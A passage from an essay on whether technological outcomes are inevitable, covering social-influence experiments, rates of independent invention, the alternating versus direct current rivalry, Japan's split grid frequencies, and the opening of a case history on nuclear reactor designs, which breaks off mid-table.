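In the most direct attempt to rerun history, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website with 48 pop songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download any they liked. The site assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with all counts at zero, so differences between them could come only from chance and from visitors influencing each other.

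The independent group's downloads measured each song's appeal. When visitors could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the results differed more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. Watts wrote in the *New York Times* in 2007 that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world.

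A reanalysis by Coco Krumme and colleagues, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), suggests how this happened. The counts affected which songs people tried, but had little effect on whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A good song could therefore fail because few people played it, and recover if more people did.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether songs recover from a false popularity ranking. Partway through a new experiment, they reversed the download counts in some worlds, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. Later visitors downloaded the promoted songs more and the demoted songs less, so the false ranking partly came true for most songs. But the very best songs climbed back over time. The reversal also led visitors to download fewer songs overall.

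Experiments outside the laboratory have found similar limits. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues donated to randomly chosen projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Other donors then gave to 70% of these projects, compared with 39% of those that received no gift from the researchers. Larger gifts attracted little more support than small ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor added a random first vote, up or down, to comments on a news site. An added upvote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average, but other users soon corrected an added downvote.

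### From small markets to large technical systems

In these experiments, early events mattered most when the options were close in quality or users could not easily judge them. Hossain and Morgan's players could see a clear difference and acted on it. The music site's visitors faced 48 unfamiliar songs and often used the counts to choose what to hear. For typists, the difference was perhaps a few per cent, too small to justify retraining. A technology with a large and obvious advantage is therefore less likely to lose through bad luck than one of several similar designs, though a large group may still fail to switch to it if each member fears switching alone.

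It is hard to tell whether big technical systems are more or less contingent than these small markets. Downloading one song did not stop anyone from downloading another, and no song drove out the others in any world, whereas a railway company could not easily run two gauges on the same track. Buyers of industrial equipment also commit far more money and may be unable to reverse their choice for decades. These differences make early events more important in big systems. But such buyers can pay for trials and expert advice, and the owner of a rival technology can subsidise early users, neither of which was possible on the music site.

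All of these experiments also held quality fixed. The song "Lockdown" was the same recording in the world where it ranked first and the one where it ranked 40th. Outside the laboratory, engineers improve the technology that people buy, so a design that wins through luck may become the better one. A comparison made decades later would then make its victory look inevitable.

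## How often the same invention is made independently

Nobody can rerun the nineteenth century the way researchers can run a music market eight times. The closest substitute is multiple invention, where two people arrive at the same device without knowing of each other's work. In such cases, the loss of either inventor would not have prevented the invention.

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases of independent invention or discovery, under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?* It included calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office within hours of each other on February 14, 1876. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected 264 cases by 1961. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle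 multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that it is discoveries made only once that need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Mark Lemley wrote that separate teams had invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from accidents.

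A discovery with a single discoverer is weak evidence against Merton, because anyone who might have made it later would probably have heard of it first and worked on something else. Lists of multiples are also weak evidence for him, because they show that multiple discovery is possible but not how common it is, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*. A list of 150 cases would be overwhelming evidence that it is common if there had been 200 inventions in total, but negligible evidence if there had been a million.

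Merton added a qualification of his own in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers must work on a problem before one of them is likely to solve it within a given time. Merton warned that if funders tried to avoid duplication by supporting only one team, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable". He also thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. Even if he is right, losing one such person could cause a long delay.

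### Potter's count of major inventions

Estimating the rate of independent invention requires a list of inventions chosen without regard to how many people made them. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, then looked for other people who had worked on each one.

Potter counted three kinds of parallel effort. In some cases, another person had only described the idea. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, but he probably never built one, and it almost certainly would not have worked with the materials of the time. In other cases, someone had made a serious attempt that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, the approach that later worked for Fritz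 Haber and Carl Bosch. In the third kind, two or more people built versions that worked or came close, as Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain did with the jet engine in the 1930s. Potter counted descriptions and failed attempts only if the underlying idea could plausibly have worked.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had some kind of parallel effort, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. These shares were similar for electrical, chemical, medical and other inventions. They showed no clear trend over the 170 years, although multiple successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century.

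The 38% is the better guide to what would have happened without the actual inventor. Lilienfeld's patent suggests that somebody would have thought of the transistor without Bell Labs, but not that anyone else would have had a working one by 1948. Potter's figures also don't support Lemley's "almost all", since 85 of the inventions had no known rival of any kind. Lemley could plausibly reply that many rivals are missing from the record, because someone who loses a race often has little reason to publish.

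Whether two efforts were independent is often a matter of judgement. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of curing rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's product, and might not have developed his method otherwise. Potter tried to exclude such cases, but some are unclear. Werner von Siemens may have taken the idea of an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky, but the only evidence is that he had access to a publication describing Pirotsky's work. Where historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted their judgement.

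Independent inventors also tend to produce different designs. Louis Daguerre's photographic process gave a single image on a metal plate, while Henry Talbot's gave a paper negative that could produce many prints. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types of steam turbine within two years of each other. Repeated independent invention is therefore evidence that a capability would have arrived anyway, but not that it would have taken the same form.

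### Rates among ordinary papers and patents

Most research is much less famous than the jet engine. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics whether another scientist had ever published their discovery first, and reported the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy's summary, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance for a complete project was about 2.5%. A scientist who completed 40 projects at that rate would have a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once, so the two answers are consistent.

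Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a more direct measure in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. The deposits show when two teams had finished the same structure before either could see the other's result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) identified 1,611 such races among 67,297 projects. Clancy, using the paper's 2020 version, estimates that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, but the real figure was about 3%, which is a reason to be wary of inventors' own accounts of how close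 their rivals were.

Patents give a much lower rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. If two parties claimed the same invention at about the same time, officials held an "interference" to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%. This misses many repeats, because rival applications generally had to arrive within three months of each other, but quadrupling the rate to cover a full year would still leave it below 0.1%. The count also includes some cases that were not true repeats. Officials found no real overlap in 46 cases, and in another 64 the rival claims had the same owner.

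| Evidence | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Potter: major inventions, 1800–1970 | A second success or near-success | 38% |
| Hagstrom: research projects, 1966 | Another scientist publishes first | About 2.5% per project |
| Hill and Stein: protein structures | A rival finishes before publication | 2.9% |
| Ganguli and colleagues: US patents | A rival claim, usually within three months | 0.02% |
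| Clancy: US patents | A later application fails because of the patent | Up to 8% in ten years |

The last figure combines two datasets. Over a decade, examiners cited about 14% of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application, and Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections ended the application. He puts little weight on the result, because some of the later applicants had copied the earlier patent, while other people who might have reinvented it found the patent first and gave up.

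Some rival inventors in the interference records may not have worked independently. They were between 1.4 and 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable inventors in the same field. In one case, two parties in Irvine, California, claimed the same way of attaching supports to artificial eye lenses. The winner, Larry Blake, had recently consulted for the other party's company. He worked on a different project there, but employees testified that the research department had no secrets. Ganguli and colleagues take this clustering as evidence that knowledge spreads locally. If so, two apparently independent inventors may both have depended on the same earlier discovery or conversation. Either inventor could then have replaced the other, but the invention might not have been made without their common source.

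### How long a missed idea would stay missed

Simultaneous discovery is only a guide to the question that matters for inevitability, which is whether someone would eventually have made a discovery if its actual author had not. Clancy connects the two with a simple calculation. If the chance that somebody finds an idea in a given year is $p$, the chance that it remains unfound after $T$ years is

$U = (1-p)^T$

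If 2% of the remaining ideas were found each year, 67% would still be unfound after 20 years. At 3% a year, 54% would be. On this estimate of 2% to 3%, most ordinary papers would have no replacement for two decades. At 10% a year, 12% of ideas would still be unfound after 20 years.

These results depend heavily on how long a period the original rate covers, so the data only weakly constrain the answer. Clancy treats 2 to 3% as a yearly chance by assuming a project takes one year. If it takes two, the share unfound after 20 years rises to between 74 and 82%. In the protein data, the 2.9% covers only the few months between deposit and publication, so the yearly chance is higher. If that wait is typically four months and rivals are equally likely to finish at any time, the chance is nearly 9% a year, and only about 16% of structures would remain unsolved after 20 years. This probably overstates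 the yearly chance, since several teams may start on a protein together when a new method makes it feasible.

The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of finding an idea never changes, which Clancy doubts. It may rise as better instruments and related findings accumulate, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. If it started at 2% and doubled every five years, only 20% of ideas would remain unfound after 20 years, compared with 67% if it stayed at 2%.

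Ideas also differ in how likely they are to be found. Suppose a fifth of them have a 10% chance of being found each year and the rest have a 0.6% chance, for an average of about 2.5%. After 20 years, 12% of the easily found ideas and 89% of the others would remain unfound. Overall, 73% would remain unfound, compared with 60% if every idea had the average chance. An average rate can therefore overstate the chance of finding a typical idea and understate the chance of finding the most sought-after ones.

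### Why important problems attract more searchers

There is good evidence that ideas people expect to matter are more likely to be discovered independently. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model how scientists choose projects, and predict that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. To test this in structural biology, they estimated how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what scientists could have known before they began. More teams worked on the more promising proteins. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that several teams solved earned an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for those that only one team solved.

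A discovery becomes more likely as more teams search for it, even if none of them is especially good. If each team has a 2% chance of success in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with five teams and 64% with 50. In practice, teams often share mistaken assumptions, so extra teams add less than this.

Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is fairly robust, while the branches and twigs are not. His 10% rate for important ideas is an illustration rather than a measurement, but Potter's count fits it reasonably well. Potter also suggests that inventors converge on the same solutions when a pressing problem, such as lamps that set off explosions in mines, draws in many people who have to work with the same available materials and methods. A new capability can have the same effect. Once people understood electricity,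 many thought of using it to send signals or produce light.

Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter replies that his list includes such cases, such as electrical induction, and that its overall rate of independent invention is still high. He acknowledges that this is only weak evidence, because he did not calculate a separate rate for those cases. His list also leaves out inventions that would have been important but that nobody has made.

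### Science divided by war and politics

If most discoveries have no ready replacement, the research of scientific communities that lose contact should diverge. The First World War provides a test, because after 1914 journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting. According to Clancy, the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%.

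Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, translated the titles of scientific papers into English and measured how similar they were. For each paper, they found the five closest titles from each group of countries. Before the First World War, American titles were about as similar to German and Austrian titles as to one another. A gap then widened every year until the war ended, and it never fully closed in the years that followed. Scientists who had relied on research from abroad also became less productive. Losing access to foreign work would have done less harm if their colleagues at home could easily have made the same discoveries.

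But the separation lasted only a few years, and similar titles indicate similar topics, not identical results. Two groups might study different subjects for a decade and still reach each other's main discoveries later. The Cold War kept scientists apart for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose 2012 study Clancy describes, compared Soviet and American mathematics before and after the Soviet collapse. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold later opened up a new field of geometry. Americans did far less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody in the United States could help with, then found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

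Other results were also found on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently developed NP-completeness, a central idea in the theory of hard computing problems. The American Ray Solomonoff published a counterpart to Kolmogorov's measure of the complexity of a string of symbols a few years before Kolmogorov did. Clancy also notes that when Soviet work became easily available, the total number of American papers and their citations changed little. This fits the view that the two sides shared the fundamental results and differed in the more specialized ones. But some papers did cross the Iron Curtain, and important ones were the most likely to, so some of the shared results may not have been independent. Clancy proposes a better test, which is to count how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached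 the West had a Western equivalent.

### The Americas before 1492

The longest separation was between the Americas and the Old World. People had settled the Americas by about 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, and later contacts such as the Norse voyages around the year 1000 did not introduce any of the technologies in the table below. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil rely on this comparison to argue that isolated civilisations converge.

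| | Old World | Americas |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Middle East, over 10,000 years ago | Mexico, 9,000 to 10,000 years ago |
| Writing | Mesopotamia, about 3200 BC | Southern Mexico, by about 500 BC |
| Bronze | Middle East, about 3000 BC | Andes, in the first millennium AD |
| Smelted iron | Widespread in the centuries after 1200 BC | None |
| Wheel | Carts by about 3500 BC | Small wheeled figures, but no known carts |

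Farming is the clearest case of convergence. People in Mexico bred maize from a wild grass, people in the Andes domesticated the potato, and people in China and New Guinea also began farming, all without learning it from the Middle East. They all started in the several thousand years after the last ice age, although humans had existed for more than 200,000 years by then. A warmer and more stable climate may explain this timing better than any pattern in how technology itself develops.

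Writing is a mixed case. The peoples of southern Mexico invented it without outside help, but the Inca governed about ten million people without it, keeping records on knotted cords that stored numbers and perhaps other information. Whether the two made the same invention depends on how broadly it is defined, since both developed record-keeping but only the Mexican peoples developed writing.

Andean metalworkers moved from hammered gold to smelted copper and then bronze, broadly the same order as in the Old World. Mexican smiths probably learned their craft from South America after about AD 600, so they don't count as another independent case. People in the Americas never smelted iron, and we can't know whether they would have with more time. Smiths in the Middle East took nearly 2,000 years to get from bronze to the widespread use of iron, and Andean smiths had been making bronze for less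 time than that when the Spanish arrived.

The wheel fits the claim of convergence least well. Mexican craftsmen made small clay animals that rolled on axles, so they understood the principle, yet archaeologists have found no sign of its most important use, in carts. The usual explanation is that Mexico had no horses or oxen, and that llamas, which lived only in the Andes, carry loads but are too small to pull heavy vehicles. This is convincing for wagons but less so for handcarts and wheelbarrows, which need no animal.

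The two hemispheres had different plants, animals and terrain, so the arrival of a technology that both produced evidently did not depend on small details. The absence of carts in the Americas is weaker evidence for contingency, because the lack of horses was a large difference in starting conditions rather than a small change in events. Starting from a list of Old World achievements can also exaggerate convergence, because the list leaves out inventions that the Old World lacked. People in Mexico, for example, were making balls from treated rubber by about 1600 BC, more than 3,000 years before Goodyear, but Europeans had no rubber trees.

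Even when both hemispheres developed the same technology, they did so at very different times. Writing appeared more than 2,500 years later in Mexico than in Mesopotamia, and bronze at least 3,000 years later in the Andes than in the Middle East. The comparison is therefore evidence that some capabilities are inevitable over very long periods, but we can infer little from it about whether a particular decade or century could have gone differently.

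### Inventions that came late

Some inventions appeared long after people could have made them. In 1733 the Englishman John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send thread across the loom by pulling a cord instead of passing it by hand. The shuttle was made mainly of wood and cord, and European weavers had used suitable looms for centuries. An idea with a 0.14% chance of being discovered each year has about even odds of remaining undiscovered for 500 years. Weaving was one of Europe's largest industries, so an important problem does not always attract enough people looking for a better solution. But the flying shuttle is a well-known example because it came so late, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

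Potter also describes a delay of this kind in the invention of the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser. In an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, he cites the historian Joan Bromberg's observation that the maser's ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Albert Einstein had described the underlying effect in 1917, and Townes's group had a working maser in 1954. Yet Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were developing the same device in Moscow at about the same time, and the three men shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics.

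The chance of inventing the maser probably rose sharply in the 1940s, when wartime work on radar gave physicists microwave equipment and taught them how to use it. If the chance had been the same every year since 1917, two groups would have been unlikely to invent it within a year or two of each other after such a long wait. A rise in the 1940s would also mean that the maser was less overdue than it looks from a list of its ingredients, and that losing one of the two groups would not have delayed it by much.

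## Case history: electricity supply

Counting independent inventions doesn't show what happens when two working designs compete for the same customers. A case history can follow one such competition closely, but it can't establish how typical it was. Historians have often retold the "battle of the systems" in American electricity supply, partly because it involved famous rivals and the first electric chair, and industries with less dramatic histories may have developed quite differently.

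### Why alternating current reached further

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. It supplied *direct current*, which flows in only one direction, at 110 volts. Edison avoided higher voltages because they made his bulbs unsteady and shocks more dangerous (Millard, 1992, *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*).

The low voltage limited how far the current could travel. Delivering a given amount of power at a lower voltage takes a larger current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. If a company wants to deliver power $P$ over a distance $L$ and lose only a fixed share of it, the copper it needs is proportional to

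$\frac{P L^2}{V^2}$

where $V$ is the voltage. Sending the same power ten times as far therefore takes a hundred times as much copper, unless the voltage also rises tenfold. Millard puts the economic limit of Edison's original system at about a mile, and that of a later version with a third wire at about six.

*Alternating current* reverses direction many times a second, so engineers can change its voltage with a *transformer*, which is two coils of wire placed close together. A changing current in one coil induces a current in the other, and if the second coil has ten times as many turns, its voltage is ten times as high. A steady current induces nothing, so a transformer doesn't work with direct current. With alternating current, a company could transmit at thousands of volts and reduce the voltage near the customer. In 1888 the engineer Sebastian Ferranti built a station at Deptford, outside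 central London, to transmit at 10,000 volts. By the formula above, that takes about one eight-thousandth of the copper needed at 110 volts.

### The rivalry of the 1880s and 1890s

Edison had a head start of about four years over George Westinghouse, who supplied his first alternating-current customer, a shop in Buffalo, in November 1886. By the end of 1887 Edison had built or taken orders for 121 central stations. Westinghouse had orders for 68 alternating-current stations and Thomson-Houston had orders for 22 (Corbel 2005, *Edison contre Westinghouse*). Alternating current had made up most of the gap in little more than a year, partly because it could serve places where customers lived too far apart for Edison's system. Edison's early lead had locked in only the cities that already had his networks.

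Some events of these years could easily have gone differently. A French syndicate cornered the copper market, and the price doubled between 1886 and 1888, which hurt Edison most because his system used more copper. Edison campaigned for legal limits on voltage, published an 84-page pamphlet of warnings and had his staff electrocute animals to demonstrate the danger. In 1891 Westinghouse almost lost control of his company in a financial crisis.

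None of these events looks decisive. Edison's copper problem eased from 1889, but alternating current kept gaining. A low voltage limit would also have hurt the many companies that lit streets with high-voltage arc lamps, so Westinghouse was not the only opponent of Edison's campaign. If Westinghouse had gone bankrupt, Thomson-Houston would still have had its own alternating-current system. *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm* (Carlson 1995) traces that system's development to bargaining between groups inside the company. Thomson-Houston merged with Edison's company in 1892, against Edison's wishes, to form General Electric, which sold both kinds of equipment. Westinghouse then lit the Chicago world's fair of 1893 with alternating current, and by the end of 1896 a plant at Niagara Falls was sending it to Buffalo.

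### The rotary converter as a gateway device

By the early 1890s many city centres had direct-current networks, with motors and lamps to match. An electricity company that wanted the advantages of alternating current seemed to face the expense of replacing them all. The *rotary converter*, which Charles Bradley patented in 1887, could avoid this by turning alternating current into direct current. Alternating current enters the machine through metal rings and makes it spin. A rotating switch reverses the connections at every half-turn, so the current leaving the machine always flows the same way. The machine could also turn direct current into alternating current. Skinner and Axtell's *The Rotary Converter* calls this arrangement an inverted converter.

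The rotary converter is the main example in David and Bunn's *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (1991), the French version of a 1988 article. They call it a *gateway* technology because it let two incompatible systems work together, and they apply the term to conventions as well as devices. Some gateways, including the rotary converter, join only two particular systems. In *Standards in transitions*, Egyedi and Spirco (2011) contrast these with standardised gateways such as the shipping container, which can join any ships, trains and lorries built to take it.

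The converter worked in both directions, but it favoured alternating current in the rivalry. *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* (Berg, 1988) summarises the argument that this technically neutral device led to the adoption of alternating current for generation and transmission. This was probably because big stations produced electricity more cheaply than small ones, and only alternating current could carry their output far enough to reach sufficient customers. Once a large station could feed an old direct-current network through a converter, the network's owner could close the small generators and keep the wires, motors and lamps, so Edison's customers became a market for alternating current instead of a barrier to it.

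On this account, the date of a fairly obscure invention mattered a great deal. If the converter had arrived ten years later, city companies would have had to meet the growing demand of the 1890s either by scrapping their networks or by building more small direct-current stations. Many would probably have built the stations, and the eventual change to alternating current would have cost more. But an alternating-current motor turning a separate direct-current generator could have done the converter's job. This pairing needed two machines and wasted more power, so joining the two systems without Bradley's invention would have been possible but more expensive.

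David and Bunn describe the result as the eviction of direct current between 1890 and 1910. That is true of generation and transmission but not of what customers used. Millard found in the trade journals of the time that direct current was still widespread in 1914, and that mixed systems dominated the early years of the century. Trams and lifts needed motors that started with great force and ran at variable speeds, and early alternating-current motors did both poorly. Even the Niagara plant's largest customer, a tram company, converted its supply to direct current. The New York subway did the same, as *Power Electronics Design* notes. Converters helped alternating current spread, but they also kept direct current in use by removing the need to replace it.

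### Whether alternating current would have won anyway

Alternating current was close to inevitable for long-distance power transmission once engineers had transformers. Several groups in Europe were already building transformers when Westinghouse entered the business. Nikola Tesla in the United States and Galileo Ferraris in Italy independently invented alternating-current motors. *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?* treats the whole system as the work of many people over decades, and it is hard to name one person whose absence would have stopped it.

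The best evidence on the other side is a system designed by the Swiss engineer René Thury, who reached high voltages by connecting direct-current generators in series. From 1906, one of his lines carried hydroelectric power more than 100 miles to Lyon, and it ran for about thirty years. High-voltage direct current was therefore possible, but putting power on the line or taking it off required large rotating machines, whereas a transformer has no moving parts. Decades of development might have narrowed that gap, since Millard reports that the two systems became more alike in performance as engineers improved both. Even so, Thury's design would have needed a very large improvement to compete with a device as simple as the transformer.

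Expectations may have affected when alternating current won. Corbel points out that it had become the accepted standard by 1893, three years before the Niagara line demonstrated its full advantage. But he also judges that it had the greater potential, so customers who expected it to win probably only hastened a result that its costs would have produced later.

The details of the winning system were much more contingent. Early companies supplied alternating current at a wide range of frequencies, now measured in hertz, or cycles per second. The Niagara engineers settled on 25 hertz, partly because rotary converters worked badly at higher frequencies, and some American railway lines still use that frequency. Edison's choice of voltage also persisted after the switch from direct to alternating current. American homes now receive about 120 volts, close to the level he picked for the bulbs of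 1882.

### Berlin, Chicago and London

In *Networks of power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared how three cities used the same technology between 1880 and 1930. His chapter titles summarise his conclusions: "the coordination of technology and politics" for Berlin, "the dominance of technology" for Chicago and "the primacy of politics" for London.

| | Power stations | Who decided | Main customers |
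|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | A few large ones | Samuel Insull's private company, which absorbed its rivals | Households, trams and businesses, at falling prices |
| Berlin | A few large ones | A private company under contract to the city | Large factories and transport |
| London | Dozens of small ones | Many separate local authorities and companies | Hotels, public buildings and wealthy homes |

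London had the technology for large-scale electricity supply. Ferranti's Deptford station was the largest yet built and was meant to power a million bulbs. It needed a large part of the city as its market to pay for itself, but the local authorities refused to give up their independence. A fire in 1890 also interrupted the supply for months, but it can't explain why Greater London still had 65 electricity suppliers, 70 power stations and ten different frequencies in 1913.

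According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes held that the lack of a large, rational system impeded London's industry, while Chicago's industrial output rose rapidly. This is harder to establish, because Chicago was growing quickly for many other reasons. *The false start*, a study of the years from 1880 to 1888, instead attributes Britain's slow start mainly to the collapse in 1882 of the country's leading electrical company, which left few firms able to develop and sell new equipment. The two explanations are compatible, since a business failure could have delayed British electrification while local politics determined the form it took in London.

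Three cities are too few to separate the effect of politics from the other differences between them, but they do show that alternating-current supply could be organised in more than one way. Alternating current favoured large networks, which gave the owners of big stations an advantage. Even so, large networks did not take over in London for decades, until Parliament created a national board in 1926 to concentrate generation in selected stations and connect them.

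### Technological momentum

The Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes* credits Hughes with introducing *technological momentum*. Outsiders can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it gains something like mass from its equipment, invested money, trained engineers, regulators and university courses. It also gains a direction, because these people and institutions have reasons to keep it growing the same way. A mature system therefore influences society more than society influences it. Egyedi and Spirco compare such systems to large tankers, which take a long time to stop or turn.

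Unlike technological determinism, Hughes's idea makes the balance between choice and technology depend on a system's age. It is also broader than lock-in because it includes people's attachment to a technology. An engineer who has spent twenty years on direct current may defend it even when switching would save the employer money.

Momentum becomes a circular explanation if a historian infers it from the fact that a system lasted, then uses it to explain why the system lasted. Manhattan's electricity company, for example, began phasing out direct current in the 1920s but did not disconnect the last customer until 2007, 125 years after Edison's first station opened. Momentum may have caused the delay, or it may simply have been cheaper to leave old direct-current lifts in place. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of what the change would have cost and what it would have saved.

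### Japan's two frequencies

Japan's electricity supply is split between two frequencies, though nobody planned it that way. In the mid-1890s an electricity company in Tokyo bought 50-hertz generators from the German manufacturer AEG, and one in Osaka bought 60-hertz generators from the American company General Electric. Each city's neighbours adopted the frequency of the system they expected to join, much as new railways adopted the gauge of neighbouring lines. Eastern Japan still uses 50 hertz and western Japan 60. Neither frequency is clearly better, and the whole country could have had a single frequency if either company had bought different generators.

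In ordinary years the split causes few problems. Each half is large enough to run efficiently on its own, and most modern appliances work on both frequencies. But because the two networks run at different frequencies, power can pass between them only through converter stations, which turn alternating current into direct current and back. In March 2011 these stations could carry only about 1 gigawatt.

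The earthquake and tsunami of March 11 that year shut down nuclear and coal plants along the eastern coast. Three days later Tokyo's power company expected demand of 41 gigawatts and could supply about 31. The converters could cover at most a tenth of the shortfall. The company cut off districts in turn for about three hours at a time over the next two weeks, and in the summer the government ordered large users in the east to reduce their peak demand by 15%.

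The frequency split caused only part of the shortage. Western companies had limited power to spare, and even with a single frequency they would have needed lines with enough capacity to carry it. The northern island of Hokkaido uses the same frequency as Tokyo, but its undersea link to the main island could carry only 0.6 gigawatts. Japan's regional monopolies had little interest in trading with each other, so they might have built weak connections anyway.

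After the disaster, officials estimated that moving the whole country to one frequency would cost the power companies around 10 trillion yen, not counting anything customers would have to replace. Japan built more converters instead, raising capacity to 2.1 gigawatts in 2021, and aims to reach 3 gigawatts by early 2028. Berg had observed decades earlier that gateways can weaken the incentive to agree on a standard, and each new converter makes a single frequency less valuable to Japan. Adding converters may still be cheaper than switching. Southern California moved from 50 to 60 hertz, but it finished in 1948, when it had far less equipment to convert.

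### The return of direct current

Since the 1950s engineers have been able to convert large amounts of power between alternating and direct current without rotating machines, at first with mercury-filled valves and later with semiconductors. This removed the main reason for avoiding direct current over long distances. Percebois (2024), in *Electricity transmission and distribution tariffs*, describes a revival of direct current, particularly at ultra-high voltage. One Chinese line carries direct current at 1.1 million volts for more than 3,000 kilometres. Over such distances the savings on the line exceed the cost of the converters at each end.

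Direct current is worth using over much shorter distances under the sea than on land. An undersea cable stores electric charge along its whole length, and alternating current has to charge and discharge it in every cycle. ETHW's *Electrical Power Conversion* explains that this would cause extreme losses. Offshore wind farms therefore often send their power ashore as direct current. GE Reports' *Power Play* gives the example of DolWin3, a German project with more than 100 miles of cable under the sea and on land.

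Direct current has also begun to return inside buildings, as *Edison's Final Revenge* (Schneider 2008) predicted. Computer chips run on it, so a conventional data centre converts its supply several times between the grid and the chip. In May 2025 the chip company Nvidia announced a design that would convert the supply once, near where it enters the building, and distribute direct current at 800 volts, starting in 2027. The higher voltage would reduce the amount of copper needed, which was also a problem for Edison's low-voltage system. A cabinet of processors may soon need a megawatt. At the usual 54 volts, that means a current of more than 18,000 amperes, and Nvidia calculated that the copper bars to carry it could weigh 200 kilograms. The grid would still supply alternating current.

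## Case history: nuclear reactor designs

The choice among nuclear reactor designs was less clear than the choice of alternating current, which could carry power so much further than its rival that it would probably have won regardless of early chance events. Engineers in the 1950s disagreed about which reactor design would produce the cheapest electricity, yet by the end of 1975 the American light-water reactor dominated the world market. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) traced this to the US Navy's choice of light water for submarines and argued that the industry had probably settled on an inferior design. The Navy's choice could have decided the outcome even if light water was not inferior, so the two claims need separate tests.

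### What the coolant and the moderator do

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases fast neutrons, which can split more atoms. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the main fuel in most reactors, so most designs include a *moderator*, which slows neutrons without absorbing too many. A *coolant* carries the heat out of the core, usually to make steam for a turbine.

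| Family | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas-cooled graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Natural or enriched uranium |
| Fast breeder | None | Usually liquid sodium | Plutonium or more highly enriched uranium |

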